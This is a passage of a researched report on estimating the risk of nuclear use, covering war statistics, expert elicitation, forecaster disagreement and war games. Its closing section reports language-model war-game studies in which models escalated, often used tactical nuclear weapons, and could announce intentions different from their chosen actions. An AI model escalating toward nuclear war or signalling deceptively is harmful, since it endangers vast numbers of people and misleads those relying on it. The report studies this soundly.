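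Even there the argument may fail. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that the risk was low. Suppose that $n$ periods have passed with $k$ catastrophes, each of which people had a chance $q$ of surviving. For a yearly or other periodic risk $p$, the probability of this history is proportional to

$$p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,q^k.$$

The factor $q^k$ does not depend on $p$, so it drops out when an analyst compares values of $p$, leaving the ordinary formula for estimating the bias of a coin. Thomas gives the example of a man who tosses a coin and whose dog sometimes barks when it lands heads. If the dog happens never to bark, the man still learns about the coin from the number of heads. As Ćirković and colleagues correctly argue, the survivors of a dangerous world see too few disasters. A dangerous world is also less likely to have survivors,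 and on Thomas's analysis the two effects cancel.

That seems right, though it makes little difference for nuclear war. Even without any correction, eighty years without a nuclear war are consistent with a risk of up to 3.7 percent a year.

Another kind of selection does affect the eight wars. Governments choose which wars to fight, and they may stay out of those most likely to turn nuclear. In 1954 American officials considered using nuclear weapons to rescue French troops at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, but the United States did not intervene, so that possible war is not in the table. If cautious leaders have avoided the most dangerous wars, the record will understate the risk under a less cautious leader.

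### The sizes of past wars

There are far more data on conventional wars. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson studied wars between 1820 and 1945 and found that new wars began at random, at a constant average rate. He also found that their sizes followed a *power law*, in which large wars are rare but much less rare than they would be if war deaths followed a bell curve.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that they hold up. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the probability of a given size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-1.53}$. The chance that a war reaches *at least* $x$ then falls as $x^{-0.53}$, and since

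$$10^{-0.53}\approx 0.3,$$

about three in ten of the wars that reach any given size above the threshold end up at least ten times as large. The rule is the same for a war of 10,000 deaths and one of a million.

Clauset uses this model to calculate a 43 percent chance of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years, and an average of one such war every 161 years. Since a new war begins every 1.91 years on average, about one war in 84 would be that deadly. The apparent peace since 1945 is consistent with the model. There were five large wars in 64 years, which Clauset defines as wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths, and the model gives a 62 percent chance of five or fewer. The pattern would have to last roughly another century to count as statistical evidence that the world had become safer.

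Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reach a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts over two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties among soldiers and civilians. The average wait between conflicts with at least 5 million casualties was 93 years. If such conflicts arrive at random at that rate, 60 years without one has a probability of 52 percent, so it is weak evidence that they have become rarer. They also find that the plain average of past casualties is too low, because a few enormous wars account for so much of the total that a sample will usually miss the worst that could happen. After correcting for this, they put the true average at least 1.5 times higher. Their sources for ancient wars are often poor, but dropping a tenth of the largest conflicts at random rarely changed the result.

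None of this gives the probability that a particular strike becomes a large war. Clauset's data include only conflicts that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, so they leave out Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which led to no war. To apply the one-in-84 figure to strikes, an analyst would also need to know how many strikes never turned into wars. The model also doesn't account for who is fighting. The figure is an average over wars between small neighbours and wars between great powers, and the power law can't be used to tell whether the risk for a war on Iran is above or below that average.

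*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by studying wars already under way. It compares battle deaths in each year with those in the year before, for civil and interstate wars between 1946 and 2008. From one year to the next, deaths had about a 10 percent chance of doubling and a 1 percent chance of growing at least tenfold. Decreases of the same size were about as common. Very heavy fighting tended to ease in civil wars, but the study found no such tendency in wars between states.

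At 1 percent a year, a war that lasts five years has a 4.9 percent chance of at least one tenfold jump. This estimate is a useful starting point for the early branches of an event tree, and it fits the National Academies' advice that narrow questions are easier to answer than the overall risk. It is still a rough average, because the evidence on wars between states comes from 97 yearly changes in 18 wars, and the model leaves out geography, military strength and the aims of the two sides. When Clauset and colleagues used their model to forecast hypothetical civil wars, most results fell between 1,000 and a million deaths.

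Battle deaths are also a poor proxy for nuclear use. A nuclear strike on a remote mountain might kill fewer soldiers than a week of heavy fighting in Ukraine, and the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Ukraine all became very large without nuclear use. Those three wars are most of the historical evidence on the chance that a large war with a non-nuclear state turns nuclear. Laplace's rule puts that chance at 20 percent, while the analyst who started at 1 percent would now estimate 0.97 percent.

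## How are experts asked, and how far do they agree?

Analysts usually ask experts for the starting probability, such as the 1 percent figure, and for the probabilities of the last steps in an event tree. An *elicitation* is a structured procedure for asking them. The procedure affects the answer a good deal, because experts on nuclear escalation can differ by a factor of a million or more in the probability they give for the same event.

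### From invitation to number

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports what was then the largest survey of nuclear experts. The researchers emailed 514 specialists and accepted only people with five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. To avoid filling the sample with one school of thought, they asked each nominator for two people who would mostly agree with the nominator about nuclear risk and two who would mostly disagree. The final sample was 110 experts and 41 *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

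The organisers then define the event. Williams and colleagues, for example, asked for the probability that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. Vague answers cause as much trouble as vague questions. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good.

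Participants next make their estimates in private, since people who hear a respected colleague's number tend to drift towards it. Booker also warns in *Elicited Expert Knowledge* that even people working alone stick too closely to their first impression, give too much weight to events they remember easily, and are too sure of themselves. When experts give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the right answer, it is often only a half or a third as wide as it should be.

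Booker advises against asking most experts for probabilities. Someone may give an event a 5 percent chance and later give a 90 percent chance that it won't happen, though the two should add up to 100. Hardly anyone can tell one in a million from one in ten million. She suggests betting odds, rankings or comparisons instead. But a ranking can't go into an event tree, so researchers who need a number have to ask for one and then look for contradictions. Williams and colleagues discarded at least one answer from 50 of their 151 participants because it contradicted the person's other answers or written reasons.

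After giving private estimates, participants usually discuss their reasons and revise. The discussion pools what they know, but it also brings back the social pressure that the private round was meant to keep out. If the estimates converge, the organisers can't easily tell whether people found the arguments convincing or just deferred to the most confident participant.

Finally, the organisers combine the estimates. Suppose five experts put the chance of nuclear use in some war at 0.001, 0.1, 1, 5 and 40 percent (invented numbers). The *mean* adds the five and divides by five, while the *median* is the middle one. For the *geometric mean of odds*, the analyst converts each probability $p_i$ into odds, multiplies the $n$ odds together, takes the $n$th root and converts the result back:

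$$o=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n},\qquad p=\frac{o}{1+o}.$$

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five above | 9.2% | 1% | 0.51% |
| The highest changes from 40% to 80% | 17% | 1% | 0.73% |
| The lowest changes from 0.001% to 0.0000001% | 9.2% | 1% | 0.08% |

The same five experts' answers can therefore produce a combined risk of 1 in 11 or about 1 in 200. The mean depends mostly on the most worried expert, while the geometric mean is sensitive to the least worried one. The geometric mean falls sixfold in the last row because one expert lowered an already very small estimate.

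The best method depends on why the experts disagree. If each has a different theory of the war and one is right, but nobody knows which, the mean is correct. The true figure then has a one in five chance of being 40 percent, which alone makes the overall probability at least 8 percent. If the experts all see roughly the same danger and their numbers differ through random errors of about a factor of ten in either direction, the geometric mean is better because the errors tend to cancel. Williams and colleagues use the median because it is simple and extreme answers can't distort it. In their earlier work, it also never gave the highest or lowest result of the methods they compared.

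### Twenty orders of magnitude

In 2024, Kwong and colleagues ran three one-day Carnegie workshops, the most detailed attempt to find out how far experts disagree about escalation. The Washington workshop was on a conflict between the United States and North Korea, the London one was on Russia and the Stanford one was on China. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear specialists, country specialists, skilled forecasters and a few psychologists. One person attended two workshops and another all three.

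Each workshop used four one-page scenarios set in 2029, and every scenario began with 25 deaths. In one, the United States prepares to station nuclear weapons in South Korea. North Korea fires at allied aircraft during an exercise and misses. The allies destroy the missile battery, killing 12 soldiers, and North Korea then attacks the air base where the weapons are to go, killing 13 people.

From there the crisis could cross a series of thresholds.

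| Threshold | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The opening crisis, with 25 dead |
| 1 | Another 100 people have died |
| 2 | The adversary has put its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary has used a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States has used a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary has used a nuclear weapon against a US state |

"Use" here includes a test or demonstration, as long as it takes place outside the country's own territory.

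Participants had to estimate the conditional probability of going from each threshold to the next, and could add jumps that skipped thresholds. The chain rule then gives the probability of reaching any threshold, and each jump adds more paths to the calculation. Participants discussed how each threshold might be crossed but did not share their estimates, which they could revise until they handed in their sheets.

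Their answers differed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The widest gap was in the estimates of the chance of reaching threshold 5 in one of the China scenarios, where the highest was twenty orders of magnitude above the lowest. Kwong and colleagues illustrate this gap by imagining that the crisis happens once a second. One participant's estimate implies that a nuclear attack on a US state would follow after eleven seconds on average, while another's implies that it would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

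Much of this gap comes from multiplying five probabilities together. If a participant thought all five steps equally likely and added no jumps, the high estimate would require about 62 percent a step and the low one about 1 in 15,000. Those figures differ by four orders of magnitude per step, which is still enormous, and by twenty over all five steps. Kwong and colleagues accept that the smallest estimates all amount to "this won't happen" and that the differences between them mean little, so they also measured the spread without the top and bottom 15 percent of answers. The remaining answers still differed by many orders of magnitude, which is why they couldn't say whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with China.

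The answers about how a war would escalate are more troubling than the spread. A war can cross or skip each of the four thresholds between 0 and 5, so there are 16 possible paths from threshold 0 to threshold 5. In discussion, most participants stressed how hard it was to predict escalation. Yet their numbers implied, on average, a 70 to 75 percent chance that a war reaching threshold 5 would get there by the single path they thought most likely. If they had considered all the paths equally likely, the figure would have been about 6 percent.

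Participants also disagreed about which path was most likely, choosing between five and eight different paths in every scenario. In one North Korean scenario, one participant was 99.999 percent sure that an attack on a US state would come straight after the opening crisis, while another was certain that the war would cross every threshold in order. A war can take only one path, so several people in each workshop must have been confident in a wrong one.

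Some of this confidence may come from the answer format, which automatically counted anyone who left out the optional jumps as certain that the war would cross every threshold in turn. Kwong and colleagues checked for this and found that respondents who added more jumps were no less confident than those who added few. But they checked only respondents who added at least one jump, so the result doesn't show how much the others raised the average.

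Participants mostly thought that a nuclear war could be contained. In about two-thirds of cases, they gave the highest probability to the nuclear fighting stopping after the adversary's first use and the lowest to it reaching a US state. They disagreed about whether the original quarrel would still matter by then. About half had the same view of the chances of containment in all four scenarios, while the rest had views that varied by scenario.

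Nuclear specialists were about as worried as the forecasters. This is only weak evidence that expertise makes no difference, because individuals' estimates differ by so many orders of magnitude that even a fivefold gap between the two groups would be hard to detect. Nuclear specialists expected a short war, so a one-year time limit would hardly have changed some of their answers. The forecasters expected a longer war and said that such a limit would have lowered their estimates.

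The three workshops agreed more closely on which steps matter most. Kwong and colleagues calculated how much the chance of reaching threshold 5 would fall if each step in turn became 1 percent less likely, and the last steps usually had the largest effect. In a single chain, every step would score the same, because cutting any factor by 1 percent cuts the product by 1 percent. The last steps score higher because more of the paths run through them, so the ranking is little help in identifying which steps a government could influence. Participants often struggled to suggest a practical way to make their own top-ranked step less likely.

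Kwong and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. They regret using a different pair of countries in each workshop, which made the results hard to compare. Some participants were new to conditional probability and still found it difficult after practising. Making the jumps optional may have favoured the step-by-step path. The estimates had no time limit beyond the length of the crisis, and participants did not have to say how uncertain they were. But Kwong and colleagues think most of the disagreement reflects how little anyone understands escalation, so a better questionnaire would not remove it. They advise forecasters to give one significant figure, or just the order of magnitude, and to state the uncertainty prominently.

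Michael Story's forecasting organisation, the Swift Centre, has published much more precise figures about one of the same conflicts. Its work with the Open Nuclear Network, the source of the Bayesian network described earlier, put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3 percent. Hu and colleagues call the deployment of American nuclear weapons in the region the most consequential thing that could raise this risk. Their own figures suggest that most of the danger lies elsewhere. An overall risk of 1.3 percent, made up of 3.4 percent with a deployment and 1.1 percent without one, implies that a deployment has a probability of about 9 percent:

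$$0.09\times 3.4\%+0.91\times 1.1\%\approx 1.3\%.$$

The second term accounts for about three-quarters of the total. Given the Carnegie results, the difference between 1.3 and 1.1 percent is also hard to trust, because another equally qualified panel might well have produced 0.3 or 5 percent.

### Why are the experts more worried?

Large surveys give more consistent results than small workshops, at least for the median. The table compares the 2024 survey with the nuclear questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In that tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. The experts in the table are those who specialise in nuclear risk.

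| Event | Year asked | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2022 | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Someone deliberately detonates a nuclear weapon, other than as a test, by 2030 | 2024 | 1% | 0.5% |
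| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 | 2022 | 4.5% | 4% |

The experts' estimates are higher than the superforecasters' in every row, but the experts disagree among themselves. In the 2024 survey, the middle half of their estimates for a catastrophe by 2045 ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent, so at least a quarter of the experts gave an estimate no higher than the superforecasters' median of 1 percent. The public's median was 10 percent. A later article based on the survey keeps the medians of 5 percent for experts and 1 percent for superforecasters, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*.

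*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views during four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, which covered other dangers as well as nuclear war. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. If the gap between them existed because the experts knew things that the superforecasters didn't, such as how governments choose nuclear targets, the discussion should have narrowed it.

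Experts and superforecasters don't seem to hold opposing theories either. Williams and colleagues asked both groups how fragile nuclear deterrence is and whether a nuclear strike would provoke nuclear retaliation, and found no statistically significant difference between their answers. With only 41 superforecasters, the survey could have missed a moderate difference, but groups that agree this closely about deterrence should not be expected to give risk estimates that differ fivefold.

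It is also possible that people who fear nuclear war are more likely to make a career of studying it. But the experts were less worried than the superforecasters about new countries getting nuclear weapons. They put the chance that Iran would acquire one by 2030 at 25 percent, against the superforecasters' 30 percent, and the chance that any other new state would at 1 percent, against 5 percent. The institute found the same pattern in 2022, when superforecasters expected more countries to have nuclear weapons than the experts did but saw less risk of anyone using them.

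Some of the gap between experts and superforecasters may come from how they express small probabilities. Williams and colleagues asked about three kinds of detonation by 2030: deliberate, inadvertent (a state wrongly believes it is under attack and strikes back) and accidental. The superforecasters' medians were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 percent. The experts' were 1, 1.3 and 1 percent, and they also gave 1 percent to a terrorist group or other non-state actor acquiring a weapon. Many experts seem to write "1 percent" for anything they consider very unlikely, while superforecasters are used to smaller numbers. This would explain the twentyfold gap over accidents even if the two groups don't really disagree about them. It explains less of the gap between 5 and 1 percent, because most people can handle probabilities of that size.

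The superforecasters' skill may not extend to such questions, because the evidence for it comes mainly from forecasts one to six months ahead. Someone who usually predicts no dramatic change will do well over six months but perhaps badly over twenty years. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, 79 specialists gave a median estimate of 20 percent for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but this doesn't prove the specialists wrong, because their estimate implied an 80 percent chance of no attack.

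Groups of superforecasters also sometimes disagree with each other. In 2022, one group's median forecast for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030 was 4 percent. Two years later, a different group gave medians of 0.5 percent for a deliberate detonation by 2030 and 0.1 percent for an inadvertent one, even though these questions set no minimum number of deaths. Part of the difference is that the 2022 forecasts covered two more years and were made at a frightening stage of the war in Ukraine. But the 2022 group gave 1.5 percent for the period up to the end of 2024, which leaves about 2.5 percent for the years after it, still several times what the later group forecast. Which group is asked, and when, can therefore matter as much as whether its members are experts or superforecasters.

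### Ukraine in 2022

The best-known forecasts from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine were about London. In March, Samotsvety (2022) combined estimates from eight forecasters, five of them its own members, of the chance that a nuclear explosion would kill someone who stayed in the city for the next month. The individual estimates ran from 0.000000005 to 0.02 percent, which Kwong and colleagues describe as a spread of seven orders of magnitude. All eight forecasters had excellent track records, so lack of skill is not a good explanation for the spread. After dropping the highest and lowest estimates, the group arrived at a combined estimate of 0.0024 percent and did not recommend leaving.

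Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America, published a reply with his own figures.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia fight a nuclear exchange within the month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.5 |
| A nuclear weapon hits London, given an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Well-informed residents fail to get out in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Those who remain die | 78% | 78% | 1 |
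| Chance of death from staying | 0.0024% | 0.037% | 15 |

Scoblic thought that the forecasters should have started their chain with a conventional war between NATO and Russia. Such a war would almost certainly come before a nuclear one, and history offers at least some evidence about how the two sides avoid fighting each other. He put the chance of a conventional war within a year at 5 percent and the chance of nuclear use in that war at 25 percent, which makes 1.25 percent a year, or about 0.1 percent a month.

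His sharpest criticism was of the 18 percent, which implies that a nuclear war in Europe would probably not reach London. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone could control such a war. Samotsvety's Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere answered that an open question does not require an estimate near 50 percent. They listed four possible outcomes: an isolated accident, a nuclear war confined to Ukraine, one confined to Europe, and one that spreads further. They argued that someone with no idea which would happen should give each 25 percent, and that fear of retaliation was a reason to go lower for London.

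Scoblic replied that one could just as well list containment on one battlefield, in one region of Ukraine, in the whole of Ukraine and in the neighbouring countries. Each extra kind of containment lowers the share left for London. He is right that counting outcomes can't settle the probability, because the answer depends on how the outcomes are divided. But his objection applies equally to the 50 percent figure, which comes from listing two outcomes.

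The two sides agreed more about how to combine forecasts. Scoblic's starting point, before he considered the war in Ukraine, was an estimate by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. She took the mean of several forecasts and put the yearly risk of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.38 percent. Yagudin and Sempere pointed out that the geometric mean of odds for the same forecasts is 0.13 percent, about a third as high, and Scoblic accepted that using it would lower his figure somewhat.

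Samotsvety's and Scoblic's estimates differ by a factor of fifteen. A factor of nearly three comes from their disagreement about whether Londoners would leave in time, which has nothing to do with the likelihood of war. Their estimates of the chance of a nuclear exchange differ by only a factor of 1.5. Their closeness offers limited reassurance, because one figure is an average across eight people who gave very different answers, and Scoblic attached heavy caveats to the other. He quoted James Acton, who later co-wrote the Carnegie study, as saying of nuclear use, "I can't even estimate the order of magnitude."

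Another panel that month did ask about Ukraine itself. Metaculus (2022) recruited 13 of its best forecasters, most of them from the top 2 percent on the site, who made private forecasts and met twice by video to discuss them. These were their medians for the rest of the year:

| Event before 2023 | Median |
|---|---|
| Russia detonates any nuclear weapon, tests included | 11% |
| A Russian nuclear weapon kills someone outside Russia | 2% |
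| A nuclear weapon explodes in Ukraine | 1% or less |
| The United States and Russia fight a full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% |

For most questions, respondents could not enter an answer below 1 percent, so the figure for Ukraine could mean 0.9 or 0.01 percent. On the question most relevant to a non-nuclear target, the answer form therefore hid the kind of disagreement seen in the London forecasts.

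Some forecasters thought a nuclear strike on Ukraine would be pointless, while others thought it might intimidate Ukraine's supporters and doubted that NATO would respond with nuclear weapons. By October, when Russia was losing ground, Samotsvety put the chance of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine within a year at 16 percent, and US intelligence agencies put the chance at 50 percent if Russian troops faced a catastrophic defeat. The three estimates differ in date, time limit and condition, so they can't show how much the forecasters disagreed. But they suggest that estimates for an attack on a non-nuclear state can rise more than tenfold in seven months as the attacker's position gets worse.

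### What carries over to a target without nuclear weapons

Most of these studies are about two nuclear-armed sides, and some leave out the case of Iran. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave Israel and the United States each a 0.1 percent chance of being the first to use a nuclear weapon by 2030, and Russia 1 percent. The question counted only attacks on a nuclear-armed adversary or its treaty allies, so a nuclear strike on Iran or Ukraine would not have counted.

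Participants in the survey to 2045 were asked which conflict would be the most likely cause if a catastrophe occurred. They spread the risk fairly evenly over five conflicts, including one between Israel and Iran. But a strike on Pickaxe Mountain would kill far fewer than 10 million people, so the medians of 5 and 1 percent are of almost no use for estimating the risk of one. Very few participants came from the Middle East, and the survey had separate sets of questions on the other four conflicts but not on Israel and Iran.

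Its most useful results for Iran concern the slow route, in which Iran builds a bomb. Experts thought an Iranian bomb would raise the risk of a catastrophe by about 50 percent, while superforecasters thought the increase would be about 20 percent. These ratios may still hold, but the estimates of 25 and 30 percent for Iran getting a bomb by 2030 are out of date, because participants made them in the spring of 2024, before either campaign against Iran. The Swift Centre has since made forecasts on the conflict between Israel and Iran within 12 hours, according to the Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*, which is at least fast enough to keep the estimates up to date.

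The survey also gives a rough idea of what might follow a first detonation. On learning that someone had deliberately used a nuclear weapon, the median expert would multiply their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 4, and the median superforecaster by 6.7. This would raise the median estimates from 5 to 20 percent for experts and from 1 to 6.7 percent for superforecasters, so both groups would still think a catastrophe unlikely. The figures should probably be lower for an attack on a country that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons, unless another nuclear power is defending it.

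Thresholds 2, 3 and 5 in Carnegie's workshops all required an adversary with nuclear weapons, so participants' optimism about containing a nuclear war and their worries about alerts don't apply to Iran. The only nuclear event left is American first use, which participants could have reached by jumping from a lower threshold, but they generally gave it little weight. Estimates for Iran would probably vary widely too, because no one has data on a president's decision to use a nuclear weapon first. Experts should disagree less about a single decision than about a chain of five steps, but estimates that differ by two or three orders of magnitude would not be surprising.

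The later article on the survey reports that experts and superforecasters saw relatively little benefit in ending the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. But they were judging how this reform would affect wars that kill at least 10 million people, many of which would begin with another country's decision. Nuclear use at Pickaxe Mountain would begin with the president's own order, so the reform could matter much more there.

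## What do scenarios and war games add?

Experts can estimate probabilities only for the routes to nuclear use that they have thought of, and scenarios and war games are good for finding routes they have missed. A *scenario* is a step-by-step story leading from the present to some outcome. In a war game, people make the decisions in such a story as it unfolds. If the people involved could really take each step, the story shows that the outcome is possible, but not how probable it is. Even in the Carnegie workshops, the scenarios only described a crisis, and participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves.

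### Starting from the end

A scenario exercise can begin with the outcome. Participants imagine that it is December 2028 and the United States has used a nuclear weapon in Iran. Each writes a short account of how it happened. The group then tries to place each account on its event tree, and any account that doesn't fit suggests a missing branch.

The tree in the earlier worked example has only one path to an American nuclear strike, in which conventional bombs fail against a buried site. A group working backwards might come up with another, in which the president sends thousands of troops to seize Iran's enriched uranium, Iranian forces surround them, and he considers using a nuclear weapon to get them out. This path does not depend on bombs failing at Pickaxe Mountain. Saving American soldiers is also the motive that raised support for nuclear use in the surveys.

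The exercise does not show how much the new branch adds to the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance of a large war, a 10 percent chance of a raid in that war, a 20 percent chance that the raid leaves troops trapped, and a 2 percent chance that this leads to a nuclear order. The branch then has a probability of 0.012 percent, which hardly changes the tree's total of 0.32 percent. If the chance of a nuclear order were 20 percent instead, the branch's probability would be 0.12 percent, as much as the path through the buried site. The exercise gives no reason to prefer 2 percent or 20 percent for that last step.

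Studying a tree closely is a poor substitute for scenarios and war games, because people rarely notice what the tree lacks. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram without three of its main branches, so the causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems". That group should have attributed about 47 percent of failures to this category, but attributed only 14 percent.

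### Why a detailed story seems likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. They asked some for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the rest for the probability that this would happen *and* that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the suspension together with the invasion (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983).

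The second figure can't be higher than the first if both are right, because every future that contains the invasion and the suspension also contains the suspension:

$$P(\text{invasion and suspension}) = P(\text{suspension})\times P(\text{invasion}\mid\text{suspension}) \le P(\text{suspension}).$$

This mistake is the *conjunction fallacy*. The Istanbul forecasters' answers were inconsistent as a group, though no individual contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The usual explanation is that people judge a story by how coherent it is. A break in relations seems unexplained until an invasion supplies a reason for it, but each added detail is also one more thing that has to happen.

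Scenario writers need detail to test whether a path to nuclear use is plausible, but that detail also makes readers overestimate the path's probability. "Israel uses a nuclear weapon by the end of 2028" must be at least as probable as any story in which it does so after a missile hits a particular Israeli base on a night when the prime minister can't reach Washington. Organisers can reduce this bias by collecting estimates of the broad event's probability before anyone hears the story.

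Dividing an event into alternatives can also raise its estimated probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 percent. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32 percent and the separate estimates added up to 53 percent. This *unpacking effect* occurs because each alternative reminds people of something they had overlooked or underrated.

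Unpacking doesn't reliably make people more accurate. Natural causes accounted for more than 90 percent of deaths, so unpacking improved the estimate for natural causes and made the one for unnatural causes much worse. Asking separately about the five routes to nuclear use in Iran would probably give a higher total than asking about nuclear use as a whole, and nobody could tell from the answers which was more accurate. Splitting each route into many steps tends to lower the estimate, but an analyst who does both has no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

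### How a war game works

In a crisis war game, at least two teams each act as a government. A group of controllers presents an opening crisis, and each team decides in private what to do and what to tell the others. The controllers then work out the combined result of the moves, tell each team what its government would plausibly know, and start the next round. Afterwards everyone meets to compare what each team meant with what its opponents thought it meant.

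Thomas Schelling, who ran such games for the US government, pointed out that even the most careful analyst cannot list the things that would never occur to him. An opponent with different aims will do some of those things.

Schelling also helped design Proud Prophet, a secret American war game played in 1983 with more than 200 people and real war plans. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, took part without most of the players knowing. When Soviet forces were about to break through in northern Germany, he authorised 11 small nuclear artillery shells to stop them. The team playing the Soviet Union replied in kind. Players used a simulated hotline to explain that the strikes were limited, but the other side did not believe them. Within a week of nuclear fighting, the two sides had destroyed Paris, London and every major city in Germany and Poland. If the strikes had been real, they alone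 would have killed half a billion people.

The plan for a limited nuclear war assumed that the enemy would recognise a limited strike and respond in the same way. In the Proud Prophet war game, senior officials saw intelligent players with a working hotline fail to do this. Afterwards, the officials largely lost interest in controlled nuclear escalation. The game would be relevant to Iran only if Russia or another nuclear power had joined the war.

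Two American games about an Israeli attack on Iran ended without nuclear use. Kenneth Pollack describes the first, a one-day game at the Brookings Institution in December 2009, in *Osiraq Redux* (2010). Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites without telling Washington, Iran struck back at Israel and at Saudi oil facilities, and by the end the United States was sending large forces to the Gulf. In the second, a 2012 military exercise reported by The New York Times, Iranian missiles hit an American warship, killed about 200 people and drew the United States into the war. Both games would have been useful to planners in 2026, when Iran did attack Gulf states and US forces. But the organisers did not design them to study nuclear use, so the fact that none occurred is weak evidence that nuclear use is unlikely.

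Researchers can learn more by running one game many times and changing a single feature. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, did this with 580 players, varying whether a team had a secret cyber weapon that could disrupt its enemy's nuclear command and whether its own command was vulnerable to cyberattack. Fear of that vulnerability gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but overconfidence in the cyber weapon encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. A similar game about Iran could give only half the teams a conventional bomb that can reach the bottom of Pickaxe Mountain. The difference between the two halves would be informative even if both used nuclear weapons far more readily than real leaders would.

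### Why the share of games is not a probability

The share of war games that end in nuclear use depends on the crisis the designers chose, so three such endings in ten games would not mean that the risk is 30 percent. The Hoover Institution notes that the planners of Proud Prophet built issues of interest to Weinberger into its scenario. NATO's exercise Able Archer, later in 1983, is a more extreme example. In the scenario that the National Security Archive (2016) published, a limited nuclear strike fails to stop the enemy and NATO commanders follow it with another. The exercise was for practising the release of nuclear weapons, so its scenario had to include their release, and every repetition would have ended in nuclear war.

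The share of war games that end in nuclear use can estimate, at most, the probability of nuclear use given the crisis being played. If that crisis has a 2 percent chance of occurring and 30 percent of games end in nuclear use, the estimated risk from that crisis is 0.6 percent. Other crises would add to the total.

The small number of games makes even the conditional probability uncertain. Three nuclear endings in ten independent games give an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 65 percent for the true rate. Proud Prophet was a single game, and by the test applied earlier to the eight wars, its nuclear ending rules out only rates below 5 percent.

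Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder, especially in the last round, when they have no later round to worry about. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a hypothesis by the political scientist John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted games produce more nuclear use because they hide the human costs. But officials may be more cautious in a game than in a war if they think their colleagues are judging them. Weinberger took part in secret partly because he worried that exposure would distort the players' decisions. Nobody can work out the net effect and correct for it without a real nuclear decision for comparison.

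### Language models as players

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, remove one of these limits because researchers can run them thousands of times. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models. In each game, copies of one model played eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions. All five models, which are now several generations old, showed some escalation, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

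The newer games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) produced far more nuclear use. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming a more severe one.

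At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. Models reached all-out nuclear attack only three times, twice because an accident turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into the maximum one. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred the opponent, which de-escalated after only a quarter of them. No model chose any of the eight concession options.

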